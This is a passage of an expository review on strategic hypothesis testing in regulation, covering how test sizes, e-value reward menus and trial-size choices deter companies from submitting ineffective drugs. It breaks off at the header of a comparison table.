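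Henry and Ottaviani interpret the history of American drug law as a move towards committing to rules in advance. In 1938, after a solvent in a medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. The FDA gradually gained the power to demand more evidence if the first results did not satisfy it, so a company could not know beforehand how much evidence would be enough. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, let the agency set standards before research starts, including the permitted margin of error. Carpenter and Ting nevertheless model the FDA of later decades as deciding case by case. Both descriptions are partly right, because the agency still has to judge each application even when it has published a statistical standard.

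Some institutions have less need to commit to a rule in advance. Si and Zhou point out that when two applicants compete for one place, picking the one with the better score is the best policy both before and after the scores arrive, so the selector has no reason to abandon it. A fixed quota of approvals may have a similar effect. Neither arrangement suits drug approval well, because a regulator has no reason to reject a good heart drug when another company has a better cancer drug.

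A government could also appoint a regulator that is more cautious than the public. Suppose that in the $1 billion market, with the full score visible and no commitment, the regulator counts the harm from a bad approval ten times as heavily as the benefit of a good one. Its threshold then stays at 2.33 with only about 1.5 bad applicants for each good one, instead of 14.8, and the public's net gain is 0.55, almost as high as with full commitment. It is hard to argue that the public itself weighs false approvals so heavily, but an agency that does may serve the public better than one that shares its preferences.

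### A Bayesian who commits

A committed Bayesian regulator has a prior over all potential products, including those whose owners will not apply. It works out who would apply under each possible rule and announces the rule with the highest average payoff. When quality varies continuously, that rule is somewhat looser than the fully deterrent test.

In Tetenov's proof, a regulator starts at the fully deterrent threshold and lowers it slightly. Owners of slightly bad products begin to apply, but they are few and each does almost no harm, so the total harm grows only with the square of the reduction. Every good product also becomes more likely to pass, and the gain from this grows in proportion to the reduction. If the reduction is small enough, the gain is larger than the harm.

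As the share of bad products in the pool rises, the regulator's best threshold approaches the fully deterrent one. In Tetenov's proof, any fixed threshold looser than that attracts bad products from a fixed range of quality. When bad products make up nearly the whole pool, the harm from that range exceeds anything the good products could contribute, and the regulator's average payoff turns negative. The average payoff under the fully deterrent threshold is always positive, so each looser threshold eventually becomes the worse choice.

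This convergence can be slow. In the $1 billion market, for example, the bad drugs might be spread evenly between zero and two standard errors below zero, with harm proportional to their distance from zero. The best committed test then has a size of about 10% if there are 20 bad drugs for each effective one, 3% if there are 200, and 1.3% if there are 2,000. With 20 bad drugs for each effective one, a regulator would gain 0.83 per effective drug from the 10% test, compared with 0.56 from a test at C/R.

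When there are just two kinds of drug, the same pool of 20 ineffective drugs to each effective one calls for a test size just under 1%. Every ineffective drug then does the full amount of harm, and all 20 of their owners would apply if the size rose above 1%. Deterring them is better than letting them apply only if there are more than about 5.5 ineffective drugs for each effective one. With five, the regulator does slightly better by letting them all apply and approving any drug that is more likely to be effective than not. A case-by-case regulator would do the same, so the power to commit has no benefit in such a pool.

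A Bayesian regulator that knows the applicant pool and can commit to a rule in advance has no reason to set the test's size at exactly C/R. The case for that level depends on the regulator not knowing the pool. Bates and colleagues note that a regulator with a prior would look for the best first move in a game against applicants whose quality it cannot see. They assume no prior and seek a maximin rule instead.

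The spread-out pool gives an idea of how much benefit a regulator gives up for this protection. Suppose the regulator believes that there are 20 bad drugs for each effective one and commits to the 10% test. If there are really 2,000, it loses 5.6 for each effective drug in the pool. A test at C/R would gain 0.56 with either pool. If the regulator's belief is right, it gives up roughly a quarter of the benefit of one effective drug by choosing the test at C/R, which a cautious Bayesian might willingly accept. The belief is also hard to check in advance, since deterred applicants leave no record.

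## What the decision to apply reveals about a product

A regulator sees only the products that companies submit, and every applicant has paid for a test. If applicants know exactly how good their products are, and the size of the test is below C/R, an application proves that the product is good. Real companies are less certain. Suppose a company uses laboratory work and early trials to estimate the probability q that its product is bad. The regulator doesn't know q and can't learn it by asking, because every company has a reason to understate it. But the company's willingness to pay for the test puts an upper limit on q.

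### A bound that needs no prior

From the company's point of view, the chance of approval is qα + (1 − q)β: the product is bad and passes anyway, or it is good and passes. Bates and colleagues derive a limit on the share of approvals that are bad from this sum:

1. A company that wants to make money applies only if its chance of approval is at least C/R.
2. The part of that chance that comes from a bad product passing is qα, which is at most α.
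3. The share of approvals that are bad is the second quantity divided by the first, so it is at most α/(C/R), or αR/C.

With a $10 million trial, a $100 million market and a test size of 2.5%, at most 25% of approvals are bad. With a 5% test, the limit is 50%. A regulator that wants to keep the share of bad approvals below some level s can set the test size at s × C/R, where C is the cost of the trial and R is the reward from approval. The regulator needs estimates of both, but no prior of its own and no knowledge of the test's power. The limit is still on a posterior probability, because the company's private belief takes the place of the regulator's prior.

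The true share of approvals that are bad can be far below the limit. In an example from Bates and colleagues, C/R is 1% and a good product has a benefit of one standard error. One company in 100 has a promising product, with an 80% chance of being good, and the other 99 know that theirs are bad. If the size is just under 1%, only the promising companies apply and about 3% of approvals are bad, although the limit is close to 100%. If the size is just over 1%, every company applies and the share rises to 93%.

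When companies differ less sharply, the pool of applicants worsens more gradually. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* proves that companies apply only if their belief in their product is above some cutoff, and that a looser test lowers the cutoff.

### How much tighter the bound can get

The second step of the proof is wasteful. It allows for q to be as high as 100%, but a company that was certain its product was bad would not apply. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, work out the highest q at which applying still pays:

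q ≤ (β − C/R) / (β − α).

Multiplying αR/C by this number gives a tighter limit on the share of bad approvals. If the regulator doesn't know the power of the test, it can set β to 100%, which is the least favourable case. For a cost of 10, a reward of 100 and a size of 2.5%, the results are:

| What the regulator uses | Highest possible q | Limit on the share of approvals that are bad |
|---|---|---|
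| αR/C alone | 100% | 25% |
| The cap on q, power unknown | 92.3% | 23.1% |
| The cap on q, power of 80% | 90.3% | 22.6% |

The decision to apply therefore reveals rather little by itself. A company may think its product has a 90% chance of being bad and still find the trial worth paying for. Most of the evidence comes from the test, which a good product is 32 times as likely to pass as a bad one. A pass turns odds of about 9 to 1 against the product into odds of more than 3 to 1 in its favour. But without the application, the regulator would have no starting odds to multiply by 32.

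A larger reward or a more powerful test raises the cap on q. A company with more to win needs less confidence to apply. If the power were 50% instead of 80%, a company would apply only if q were 84% or less, and the limit on bad approvals would fall to 21%. Weak tests also reject more of the good products that companies submit, so this isn't an argument for using them.

No formula that uses only the cost, the reward, the size and the power can give a limit lower than 22.6%, because some applicants reach it exactly. If 1,000 companies each have a q of 90.3%, and so just break even, about 903 of their products are bad and 97 are good. The test approves about 23 of the bad ones and 77 of the good ones.

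Shi and colleagues show that a mixture of companies isn't guaranteed to do better, even at most test sizes. They build pools in which each loosening of the test draws in a new, more doubtful type of company that makes up 99% of all applicants. With 20 types, the true share comes within 0.2 percentage points of the limit at all 20 test sizes where a new type enters. Such a pool is contrived, and a product that its company thinks has an even chance of being good has only a 3% chance of being bad once approved. But to rely on anything better than the limit, a regulator must know more about its applicants, perhaps by letting them choose from a menu of tests, as in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025).

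The limit also applies only to approved products as a group, and can be badly wrong for a particular one. For the break-even companies, with normally distributed errors, a product that only just passes has a 66% chance of being bad. Products with stronger results bring the group's average down to 22.6%. Bates and colleagues leave open whether a comparable limit exists for a product with a given test score. A regulator that has committed to its threshold must still approve a product that only just passes.

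### Cautious applicants and less valuable bad products

The calculations so far are for companies that care only about average profit. Shi and colleagues also consider companies that dislike risk and so need a better chance of approval before they will apply. An application from such a company is stronger evidence that it believes in its product, so the regulator can use a looser test.

The size of this effect depends on how much the company has to lose. In one simulation, a highly risk-averse company has wealth of 20, and a trial costs 10 with a reward of 100. The company applies only if its chance of approval is at least 22%, compared with 10% for a company indifferent to risk. This caution lowers the limit on bad approvals under the 2.5% test from 22.6% to 8.5%, and raises the test size at which owners of bad products start to apply from 10% to 22%. With wealth of 5,000, however, the same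 company applies at a chance of 10.1%. A regulator can therefore count on caution in small companies that stake everything on one product, but hardly at all in large ones.

Uncertain rewards have a similar effect on cautious companies. If sales are hard to predict, a cautious company that applies anyway must be fairly confident in the product itself. A regulator that misjudges how cautious companies are can make its test too strict or too lenient. If it assumes that cautious companies are indifferent to risk, it may choose a test so strict that no one applies.

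Bad products may also earn less than good ones. If a bad product earned 50 and a good one 100, the limit under the 2.5% test would be 20% instead of 22.6%, a modest gain. But the ceiling on the size in the deterrence condition would double, from 10% to 20%. The benefit to the regulator grows faster as the reward falls. Cutting the reward for a bad product from 100 to 75 raises the ceiling from 10% to 13%, while cutting it from 50 to 25 raises the ceiling from 20% to 40%.

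### Is a size of C/R still low enough?

With perfectly informed applicants, a test of size C/R keeps out every bad product. Tetenov reaches a different answer from Shi and colleagues on whether the test still protects the regulator when applicants are unsure.

Suppose a drug in the $100 million market either has no effect or has a benefit of 2.49 standard errors, and the test's size is 10%. The company believes its drug has a 95% chance of being useless. The drug passes 10% of the time if it is useless and 89% of the time if it works, so its overall chance of passing is 13.9%. The trial costs $10 million and brings in $13.9 million on average, so the company applies. At this size a useless drug breaks even on average, so any chance that the drug works makes applying profitable.

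If approving a useless drug does as much harm as approving an effective one does good, the public expects to lose from this application, because 68% of such approvals are bad. Shi and colleagues prove that when every bad approval counts equally, a test is maximin only if their limit on the share of bad approvals is no higher than

benefit of a good approval / (benefit of a good approval + harm of a bad one).

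With equal benefit and harm, this is 50%, and the size has to be about 5.3% for the drug in the example. If a bad approval does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the size has to be about 2.8%. Both sizes are well below C/R.

Tetenov assumes instead that the regulator's payoff is proportional to the product's effect. A drug with no effect then does no harm, and the same application is good for the public, since it has a 5% chance of a real benefit and no risk. Harmful drugs pass less than 10% of the time, so a company expects to lose money if its drug is harmful.

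Tetenov's proof compares what the applicant and the public gain at each level of quality. When the size at zero benefit is C/R, both gain nothing from a product with zero benefit, gain from a better one and lose from a worse one. He shows that, for some positive rate r, the applicant gains at most r for each unit of benefit to the public and loses at least r for each unit of harm. Averaged over the quality levels the applicant thinks possible, its expected profit is at most r times the public's expected gain. So if the public's expected gain is negative, the applicant expects a loss and does not apply.

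The proof requires two conditions. First, a small improvement in the product must not raise the chance of passing the test by a larger percentage for good products than for bad ones, which holds when estimates have normally distributed errors. Second, the applicant's reward must be concave in quality, meaning that each further improvement adds no more to the reward than the one before.

Tetenov gives an example of what happens without concavity. Approval is worth 0, 1 or 10 to the applicant, depending on whether the product's effect is −1, 0 or +1. The test costs 0.5 and has a standard error of 1. Since a product with zero effect earns 1, C/R is 50%, and the regulator approves anything with a positive estimate. An applicant thinks there is a 90% chance that the effect is −1 and a 10% chance that it is +1. A product with an effect of +1 passes 84% of the time, so the applicant expects to gain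 10 × 84% × 10% − 0.5, or 0.341. The public's expected loss is 0.059, because the harmful version passes 16% of the time and is nine times as likely as the beneficial one.

The applicant is paying for a chance at the large reward, but the regulator has set the test's size using the small one. Using the large reward of 10 instead gives a size of 5%. The good version then passes only 26% of the time, and the applicant stays out. This change also makes the test much stricter for everyone else. The problem is likely to arise in markets where a few outstanding products earn most of the money.

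The two results conflict less than they seem to. A regulator that considers useless drugs harmful can keep Tetenov's approach by subtracting that harm from every drug's benefit. Suppose a drug is worth approving only if its benefit is above half a standard error. A drug exactly at that level should pass 10% of the time, which puts the threshold at 1.78 standard errors. A useless drug then passes only 3.7% of the time, and the company with the 95% chance of a useless drug would no longer apply. Tetenov's result can't accommodate a regulator that considers a drug just short of the standard as bad as one far short of it. That is an odd way to view harm to patients, but it may suit a product that either has a dangerous defect or doesn't.

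### Applicants who overrate their products

All of these results rely on the applicant's own probabilities. Tetenov explicitly assumes that the regulator considers the applicant's beliefs rational and would adopt them if it could see them. If applicants are overconfident, the bound can fail. Suppose that 1,000 companies enter the $100 million market under the 2.5% test, each believing that its drug has a 20% chance of working, when the true figure is 2%. They think they have an 18% chance of approval, so they all apply. On average, 16 effective drugs and 24.5 ineffective ones pass, so 60% of approvals are for ineffective drugs, compared with the bound of 25%.

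Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence, in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, that people who run clinical trials are too optimistic. They asked the scientists in charge of newly registered trials how likely they were to get a statistically significant result on their main outcome. For the 104 trials with known results, the average forecast was 59.6%, but 43.3% succeeded. Answering "50%" every time would have been just as accurate by the usual measure of forecasting error. The scientists did have some ability to tell which trials would succeed. When a successful trial was compared with an unsuccessful one, the successful trial had the higher forecast about three times in four.

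These figures may not hold for companies deciding whether to spend their own money. Only 17% of the scientists contacted took part, and more than three quarters of the 104 trials had no commercial sponsor. Optimism can be much greater where applying is cheap. In *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, the median author estimated a 70% chance that a submitted paper would be accepted, nearly three times the actual rate, even though the survey had mentioned previous years' acceptance rates.

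Trial plans provide weaker evidence. According to *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size*, 40 of 50 trials were designed for a larger effect than they found. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* reports the same for four out of five heart trials, but describes some overestimation as inevitable in trials meant to show that a treatment is better. Benjamin and colleagues add that researchers may assume a large effect because they know they can't recruit enough patients to detect a small one.

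A regulator can allow for a known degree of optimism. If applicants overestimate their chance of approval by a factor of at most k, their true chance is at least C/(kR), and the limit on the share of bad approvals becomes kαR/C. Dividing the size of the test by k restores the original limit. The average forecasts in the study by Benjamin and colleagues were 1.38 times too high, which would raise a limit of 25% to 34%. A threefold overestimate would raise it to 75%. But an average over all companies is probably too low a value for k, because among companies with equally poor prospects, those that overrate their products are the most likely to apply.

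Bates and colleagues have a different reply, which doesn't depend on what applicants believe. If 1,000 companies each spend $10 million to compete for rewards of $100 million, they need 100 approvals between them to break even. Under the 2.5% test, at most 25 bad products pass on average, even if every product is bad. So if the products are good enough for the companies as a group to break even on average, at most 25% of approvals are bad. The overconfident companies in the example above spend $10 billion and earn about $4 billion. In general, if half of all approvals were bad, companies would lose at least $5 million per trial on average. Bates and colleagues argue that losses on this scale would be visible, and that the drug industry, which has to cover many costs besides trials, could not have survived them.

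This is a good reply for an industry with a long financial record, but it assumes that every trial has the same cost and every approval the same reward. Suppose that 25 other companies have effective drugs for markets worth $350 million each. Under the same test they would earn $6.75 billion after trial costs, enough to make the industry profitable despite the losses of the 1,000 overconfident companies. Yet 60% of approvals in the $100 million market would still be bad. The regulator therefore has to look at profits separately for each kind of product. It also has to wait for a financial record, because investors in a young industry may finance losses for years before anyone can tell whether the applicants were right about their products.

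## Rewards that rise with the strength of the evidence

A product that only just passes its test is much more likely to be bad than one with outstanding results, yet an approve-or-reject rule gives both the whole market. Bates and colleagues let the reward depend on the data instead. They call the agreement a statistical contract, and it works as follows:

1. The regulator publishes a menu of reward functions. Each function states, for every possible test result, the most that the applicant may earn.
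2. The applicant, knowing the product's quality, decides whether to enter. If it enters, it picks one function from the menu.
3. The applicant pays C for the test.
4. The data arrive, and the applicant receives a licence to earn up to the amount that its function gives for that result.

Approve-or-reject testing is a menu with one reward function, which gives the applicant R for a pass and nothing for a fail. A richer menu might include a function that gives a licence worth $30 million after a modest result and one worth $800 million after an excellent result.

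### Which reward functions keep bad products out

A function f grants a licence f(Z) when the data are Z. The owner of a bad product pays C to enter and expects to earn the average of f(Z), so entering is unprofitable if that average is at most C, or equivalently if the average of f(Z)/C is at most 1.

Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value, meaning a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. A menu therefore makes bad products unprofitable exactly when every function on it, divided by C, is an e-value. (If the average is exactly 1, the owner breaks even and is assumed to stay out.) A large e-value is strong evidence because bad products rarely produce one. For example, the chance that a bad product produces an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the average would be above 1.

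Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, show that every yes-or-no test fits this definition. A test of size α corresponds to an e-value of 1/α for a pass and zero for a fail. The reward for passing a 5% test can therefore be up to 20 times the cost of the trial, or $200 million for a $10 million trial. This is the same limit that the deterrence condition sets.

The likelihood ratio gives a reward that rises gradually. It states how many times as likely a result is from a good product as from a bad one. For a drug with a true benefit of 2.49 standard errors, compared with a drug that has no effect, a $10 million trial would earn these licences:

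| Estimated benefit, in standard errors | Likelihood ratio | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | $0.45 million |
| 1.24 | 1 | $10 million |
| 1.64 | 2.7 | $27 million |
| 2.49 | 22 | $222 million |
| 3 | 79 | $790 million |

An applicant whose result just passes the customary 5% test receives less than three times the cost of the trial. The owner of a drug with no effect would receive $10 million on average, exactly what it paid for the trial.

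### Why the regulator should offer every such function

Bates and colleagues prove that a menu is maximin if and only if it makes bad products unprofitable. Tetenov's argument for tests also shows that a menu is maximin if it makes bad products unprofitable. For the converse, suppose that some function on the menu pays the owner of a bad product more than C on average. Those owners enter. Because the benefit from a good product has an upper limit, the regulator's average payoff is negative when almost all products in the pool are bad, so the menu is not maximin.

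Many menus meet this standard, including one that offers nothing. A further theorem shows that the best is the full menu, which contains every function that averages at most C for every bad product. The theorem assumes that the regulator's payoff from a good product rises linearly with the size of the licence. Only owners of good products enter, so raising their average licence also raises the public's average benefit. Adding functions to the menu gives these owners more ways to raise their average licence, whatever the mix of products in the pool.

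The full menu is infinite but easy to run. The applicant proposes a function, and the regulator calculates what it would pay on average for a bad product. The regulator accepts the function if that average is no more than C.

The straight-line assumption is more doubtful. Bates and colleagues argue that a drug's profits should rise with its effectiveness and the number of people who take it. But suppose that in a $1 billion market, the first half of sales goes to the sickest patients and provides 90% of the health benefit. A licence for $500 million allows a 2% test, which the effective drug in the table passes 67% of the time, so the public gets 60% of the full benefit on average. The company would prefer a 1% test for the whole market, which gives the public only 56%, so the regulator would do better to limit every licence to $500 million. Even without the straight-line assumption, the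 full menu attracts at least as many good applicants as any other menu that deters bad ones.

### The applicant chooses a fixed-size test

An applicant that cares only about average profit will not choose the gradual licences in the table. Suppose its market is worth R, so any licence amount above R is useless. Each dollar added to the licence for a particular result uses up the allowance of C in proportion to how often a bad product would produce that result, and benefits the applicant in proportion to how often its own product would. The applicant therefore does best by spending the allowance on the results with the highest likelihood ratios.

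The applicant sets the licence at R for the results with the highest likelihood ratios and works down the list until the allowance runs out, which happens when a bad product's chance of winning R reaches C/R. The licence is zero for the remaining results. This rule is a likelihood ratio test of size C/R, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test of the same size has more power.

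In the $1 billion market, the effective drug passes this test 56% of the time and so earns about $560 million on average. The gradual licences would earn it only about $420 million, because part of the allowance goes to weak results and part to licences larger than the market.

A statistical contract also removes a company's reason to understate its market. If a company with a $1 billion market claimed a $200 million one, it could have a 5% test, but the contract would limit its earnings to $200 million, so a bad drug would only break even. The regulator doesn't need to know the market's size, since the company's best choice already takes it into account. The regulator still has to check the cost, C, because exaggerating it would increase the allowance.

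Companies that dislike risk also stay out if their product is bad, but they may not want the all-or-nothing reward that applicants indifferent to risk choose. Bates and colleagues derive a reward that rises smoothly with the evidence for an applicant that values a licence by the square root of its dollar value, so that $400 million is worth only twice as much as $100 million. If the size of the market is unlimited, the best licence for such an applicant has a dollar value proportional to the square of the likelihood ratio.

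### A fixed 5% rule against the full menu

Bates and colleagues compare the full menu with a 5% test for drugs that either have no effect or have a benefit of one standard error. With normally distributed errors, their example gives:

| R/C | Rule | Threshold, in standard errors | Do owners of bad drugs apply? | Good drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fixed 5% test | 1.64 | No | 26% |
| 5 | Full menu | 0.84 | No | 56% |
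| 50 | Fixed 5% test | 1.64 | Yes, and 5% of them pass | 26% |
| 50 | Full menu | 2.05 | No | 15% |

When the reward is five times the cost, both rules deter applicants with bad drugs, and the 5% test is needlessly strict. Under these assumptions, the menu more than doubles a good drug's chance of approval, though Bates and colleagues describe its advantage in power as slight.

Under the 5% test, the owner of a bad drug expects to earn 2.5 times what it spends when the reward is 50 times the cost. The menu keeps these drugs out but also approves fewer good ones, so which rule is better depends on the ratio of bad drugs to good ones in the pool. For a severe disease, Bates and colleagues assume that approving a good drug does ten times as much good as approving a bad one does harm. The menu is then better only if there are more than about 23 bad drugs for each good one. For a mild disease,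 they assume that approving a good drug does only four-sevenths as much good as approving a bad one does harm, and the menu is better once there are more than 1.3 bad drugs for each good one.

### Sorting applicants by what they believe

Applicants are often unsure about their products, and the decision to apply shows only that their doubt is below some limit. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* shows how a menu of options, each combining a test size, a reward and a cost, can reveal an applicant's exact belief.

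Suppose the reward is 100, a good product has a benefit of one standard error, and the regulator wants at most 25% of each kind of applicant's approvals to be bad. The regulator then needs a test with a size of 0.4% for applicants that think their product has an 80% chance of being bad, but can use a size of 17.6% for those that put the chance at 50%. If it asked applicants for their estimates, they would all say 50% to get the easier test.

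The regulator can instead offer the strict test at a cost of 1.3 and the looser test at a cost of 30. The more confident applicant would pass the looser test 35% of the time and make an average profit of about 5, compared with 1.4 under the strict test, so it chooses the looser test. The doubtful applicant would pass the looser test 25% of the time and lose about 5 on average, so it chooses the strict test and breaks even. The regulator can therefore infer each applicant's belief from its choice.

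The general result holds because, under any one contract, the applicant's expected profit falls in a straight line as its product becomes more likely to be bad. A menu sorts every applicant correctly exactly when each contract's line touches a falling convex curve from below at the belief for which the regulator designed that contract. The curve's height is the applicant's expected profit, which must not be negative.

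With such a menu, the regulator achieves the same error rates as if it knew every applicant's belief. If it can adjust rewards as well as costs, it can make the extra amount it pays compared with a single contract as small as it likes. However, it has to know the power of the test.

If the market fixes the reward, only one menu sorts applicants correctly, and it works only for tests that are strict enough. For a drug with a benefit of 2.49 standard errors, the largest usable test size is about 11%. Suppose the reward is $100 million and the limit on bad approvals is again 25%. A confident applicant thinks its drug has a 50% chance of being bad, and a doubtful applicant thinks the chance is 90%. Their ideal test sizes are 33% and 2.6%, respectively. Moving from the 2.6% test to the 33% test is worth $28.5 million to the confident applicant and $29.7 million to the doubtful one, so any surcharge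 that deters the doubtful applicant also deters the confident one.

### Rewarding honest claims about the effect

A regulator may also want applicants to state how large an effect they expect before the trial. Ramdas (2026) explains in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* that the likelihood ratio is a poor reward for this purpose. If the ratio depends on the effect the applicant claims, a larger claim always raises the average reward for any good product, so every applicant exaggerates.

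Letting applicants also report how noisy their data are can make a bad product profitable. Suppose a useless product's results have a standard deviation of 1, but its owner reports 0.8 and claims an effect of 1. The average reward is then 1.55 times the cost. To prevent this, each reward function must average at most C for a bad product at every possible noise level, whatever the applicant reports.

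Ramdas constructs a menu that meets this requirement for normally distributed data. If the applicant claims an effect of m and the trial gives a result of x, it receives

C × [1 + η(K(x − m) − K(x))], where K(x) = exp(−x²/2a).

The regulator chooses a positive constant a and a constant η between 0 and 1. K is a bell-shaped curve, so the reward is high if the result is close to the claim and low if it is close to zero. The results scatter evenly around the true effect, so the honest claim earns the most on average whatever the noise level, and the applicant doesn't need to know that level. On average, every owner of a good product makes a profit and every owner of a bad one makes a loss.

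The incentives can be weak. Suppose the trial costs $10 million, η is 0.5, and the standard deviation, the true effect and a are all 1. The licence is then always between $5 million and $15 million. An honest applicant makes about $0.8 million on average, and an owner of a useless product who makes the same claim loses about as much. Ramdas strengthens the reward for evidence by adding a component that doesn't depend on the claim and, for good products, grows without limit as the planned trial gets larger.

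Ramdas also considers data that cannot be negative and may follow any distribution with a finite average. With two independent observations, the regulator can reward honest reporting of any average above its standard. One observation is not enough if each reward function must also be admissible, meaning that no other function that deters bad products pays more for some results and no less for the rest.

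All these results hold only if applicants are indifferent to risk and can use their whole licence, so a company whose market is smaller than its licence might still gain by making a false claim.

### Paying in stages

A long trial produces evidence gradually, and a company may want to start selling before it ends. Chugg and colleagues use a running measure of evidence that is an e-value no matter when anyone decides to stop the trial. For a bad product, the chance that this measure ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. The regulator can promise a payment r₁ when the evidence first reaches a₁, a further payment r₂ when it first reaches a₂, and so on. Bad products are unprofitable if

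r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C.

Suppose C is 10 and the regulator pays 100 when the evidence reaches 20 and a further 500 when it reaches 100. A bad product has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 and at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, so each payment is worth at most 5 on average. The total is at most 10, so the two payments use up the whole budget and the owner cannot expect a profit.

The owner of a bad product does not benefit from choosing when to stop, because the calculation already accounts for the possibility that the evidence reaches each level at any time. The applicant keeps the first payment even if the evidence later weakens.

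Early payment makes the full reward harder to reach. The regulator could pay all 600 in a single payment when the evidence reached 60, since 600/60 is also 10. Under the staged contract, an applicant with a good product receives the first 100 sooner, but the evidence must reach 100 before the regulator pays the remaining 500. Chugg and colleagues compare staged rewards to conditional approval, in which a regulator lets a drug onto the market on interim evidence and widens its use as more data arrive.

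### Where regulators could grade rewards

Graded rewards are easiest to use where the same party judges the evidence and controls the payment. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts*, give the examples of a digital platform that divides user traffic among competing apps and a large drug company that funds start-ups after pilot studies. To deter bad applicants, the payer must again keep each one's average share at or below its cost. But if applicants compete for a fixed budget, even one with strong evidence may lose money, because rivals whose evidence grows faster can take nearly all of the budget.

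Drug regulators have less control over rewards. As Bates and colleagues note, the FDA does not cap prices or profits. A regulator could approve a drug for fewer patients or a shorter period, but it would have to estimate how much that limited approval was worth to the company.

A cap on sales would also be hard to enforce. If the contract works, every drug on the market is effective, so enforcing the cap would mean stopping sales of a useful drug. Companies that expected the regulator to give in could claim a small market, take the looser test and then sell to everyone. Taxing away profits on sales above the cap would keep the drug available, but that usually requires powers only a legislature can grant.

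A regulator that can only approve or reject loses nothing from that limit if it knows the size of the market and applicants are indifferent to risk, because they would choose an all-or-nothing reward anyway. It does lose if it doesn't know the market's size. If a $10 million trial could lead to a market worth anywhere from $200 million to $1 billion, the regulator has to use a test size just under 1%. An effective drug with a $200 million market then passes 56% of the time, but would pass 80% of the time if its owner could choose a 5% test from the full menu.

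The regulator could recover some of this loss by varying the cost to companies instead of the reward. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* suggests that the FDA could ask for a down payment or impose extra trial requirements. With a fee of just over $40 million on top of the $10 million trial, a 5% test would deter bad drugs even in the $1 billion market. If companies could choose between this and the 1% test without a fee, owners of effective drugs with markets of $200 million or more would expect to do better by paying, and their drugs would pass 80% of the time. For a $100 million market, the 1% test would be the better choice. However, a small company might be unable to raise the fee and would then have to take the 1% test even if its drug had a large market.

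## Applicants who choose how much to test and how many claims to make

The deterrence condition compares the reward from approval with the cost of the trial. In the examples so far, that cost was given. In practice, a company decides how many patients to enrol. It can also use one trial to seek approval for several drugs, or for one drug in several groups of patients. Both choices affect whether a bad product is worth submitting.

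### The cheapest trial sets the threshold

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* models a trial in which the treatment either works or fails for each patient. The existing treatment works for a known share of patients, called the baseline, and a new drug is bad if it works for a smaller share. The company knows its drug's true success rate. It pays a fixed cost to run a trial plus a cost per patient, and it chooses the number of patients within a permitted range. The regulator announces a single p-value threshold for trials of every size.

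Suppose the baseline is 50%, the fixed cost is $4 million, each patient costs $20,000, and approval is worth $100 million. The regulator requires at least 100 patients, so the smallest trial costs $6 million.

Enrolling more patients makes a good drug more likely to pass and a bad drug less likely, because a bad drug can pass only by luck. The owner of a bad drug therefore runs the smallest trial allowed, which is also the cheapest. A drug exactly as good as the baseline passes with probability α whatever the trial's size, so its owner has no reason to pay for extra patients either.

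The critical threshold is the level at which the owner of a drug exactly as good as the baseline breaks even:

critical threshold = (fixed cost + cost of the smallest permitted number of patients) / R.

In the example, the threshold is 6%. It comes from the deterrence condition, with C as the cost of the smallest trial a company could run. A regulator that used the cost of a typical trial would set the threshold too high. If most companies enrolled 300 patients, at a cost of $10 million, C/R would appear to be 10%. But under a 10% test, a company could run a 100-patient trial of a drug no better than the baseline and make $4 million on average. Drugs with success rates as low as 48.6% would also be worth submitting.

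As with a fixed trial, no stricter threshold does better than the critical one, since it would only keep more good drugs off the market. Companies enrol fewer patients when the test gets easier, and the smaller trial lowers their chance of passing, but *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* proves that this loss never outweighs the direct benefit of the easier test. For example, if the regulator relaxes the threshold from 3% to 6%, the owner of a drug with a 55% success rate cuts its trial from about 1,125 patients to 950, but the drug's chance of approval still rises from 93.1% to 93.8%.

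The best threshold may be looser than the critical one. Under an 8% test, drugs with success rates down to 49.3% are worth submitting, but the chance of approval for a drug with a 51% success rate rises from 9% to 11%. Whether the looser test is better depends on how many drugs lie on each side of the baseline and how the regulator weighs false approvals against false rejections. In the model, every false approval counts equally, however slight the harm, so a regulator that gives enough weight to false approvals will stay at the critical threshold.

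### Why an easier test can produce more failures

Suppose there are 100 good drugs with a success rate of 55% and another 100 with a success rate of 51%. Under a 3% test, the owners of the weaker drugs would lose money on a trial of any size, so only the stronger drugs enter trials, and 7 of them fail. Under a 6% test, all 200 drugs enter. The owners of the weaker drugs enrol only 100 patients each, because further patients would cost more than they would add to expected revenue. Of the drugs tested, 91 of the weaker ones and 6 of the stronger ones fail.

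Relaxing the test therefore raises the number of good drugs that fail from 7 to 97, but it also raises the number approved from 93 to about 103. None of the 100 weaker drugs reached the market under the stricter test, but no one counted them as failures because their owners never applied.

How relaxing the test affects failures among good applicants depends on how many drugs are only slightly better than the baseline. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* simulates pools of drugs whose success rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, cut off at 40% and 70%, with a baseline of 50%. When the average success rate is 53%, failures among good applicants rise as the regulator relaxes the test towards the critical threshold. When the average is 62%, they rise and then fall, and when it is 67%, they fall throughout. Regulators seldom learn which rejected drugs were good,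 and even one that did could mistake a useful reform for a harmful one if it looked only at the drugs that entered trials.

### Larger trials and looser tests

Under a single threshold, the owner of a slightly good drug runs a small trial that will probably fail. The regulator could instead require more patients and relax the threshold accordingly. If the minimum were 300 patients, the smallest trial would cost $10 million, and the critical threshold would rise to 10%.

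The regulator could also set a different level for each trial, equal to that trial's own cost divided by the reward. Tetenov points out that such a rule deters the owners of bad products whatever trial they choose. In the example, the three rules have these results:

| Rule | Patients enrolled, 55% drug | Chance of approval, 55% drug | Patients enrolled, 51% drug | Chance of approval, 51% drug |
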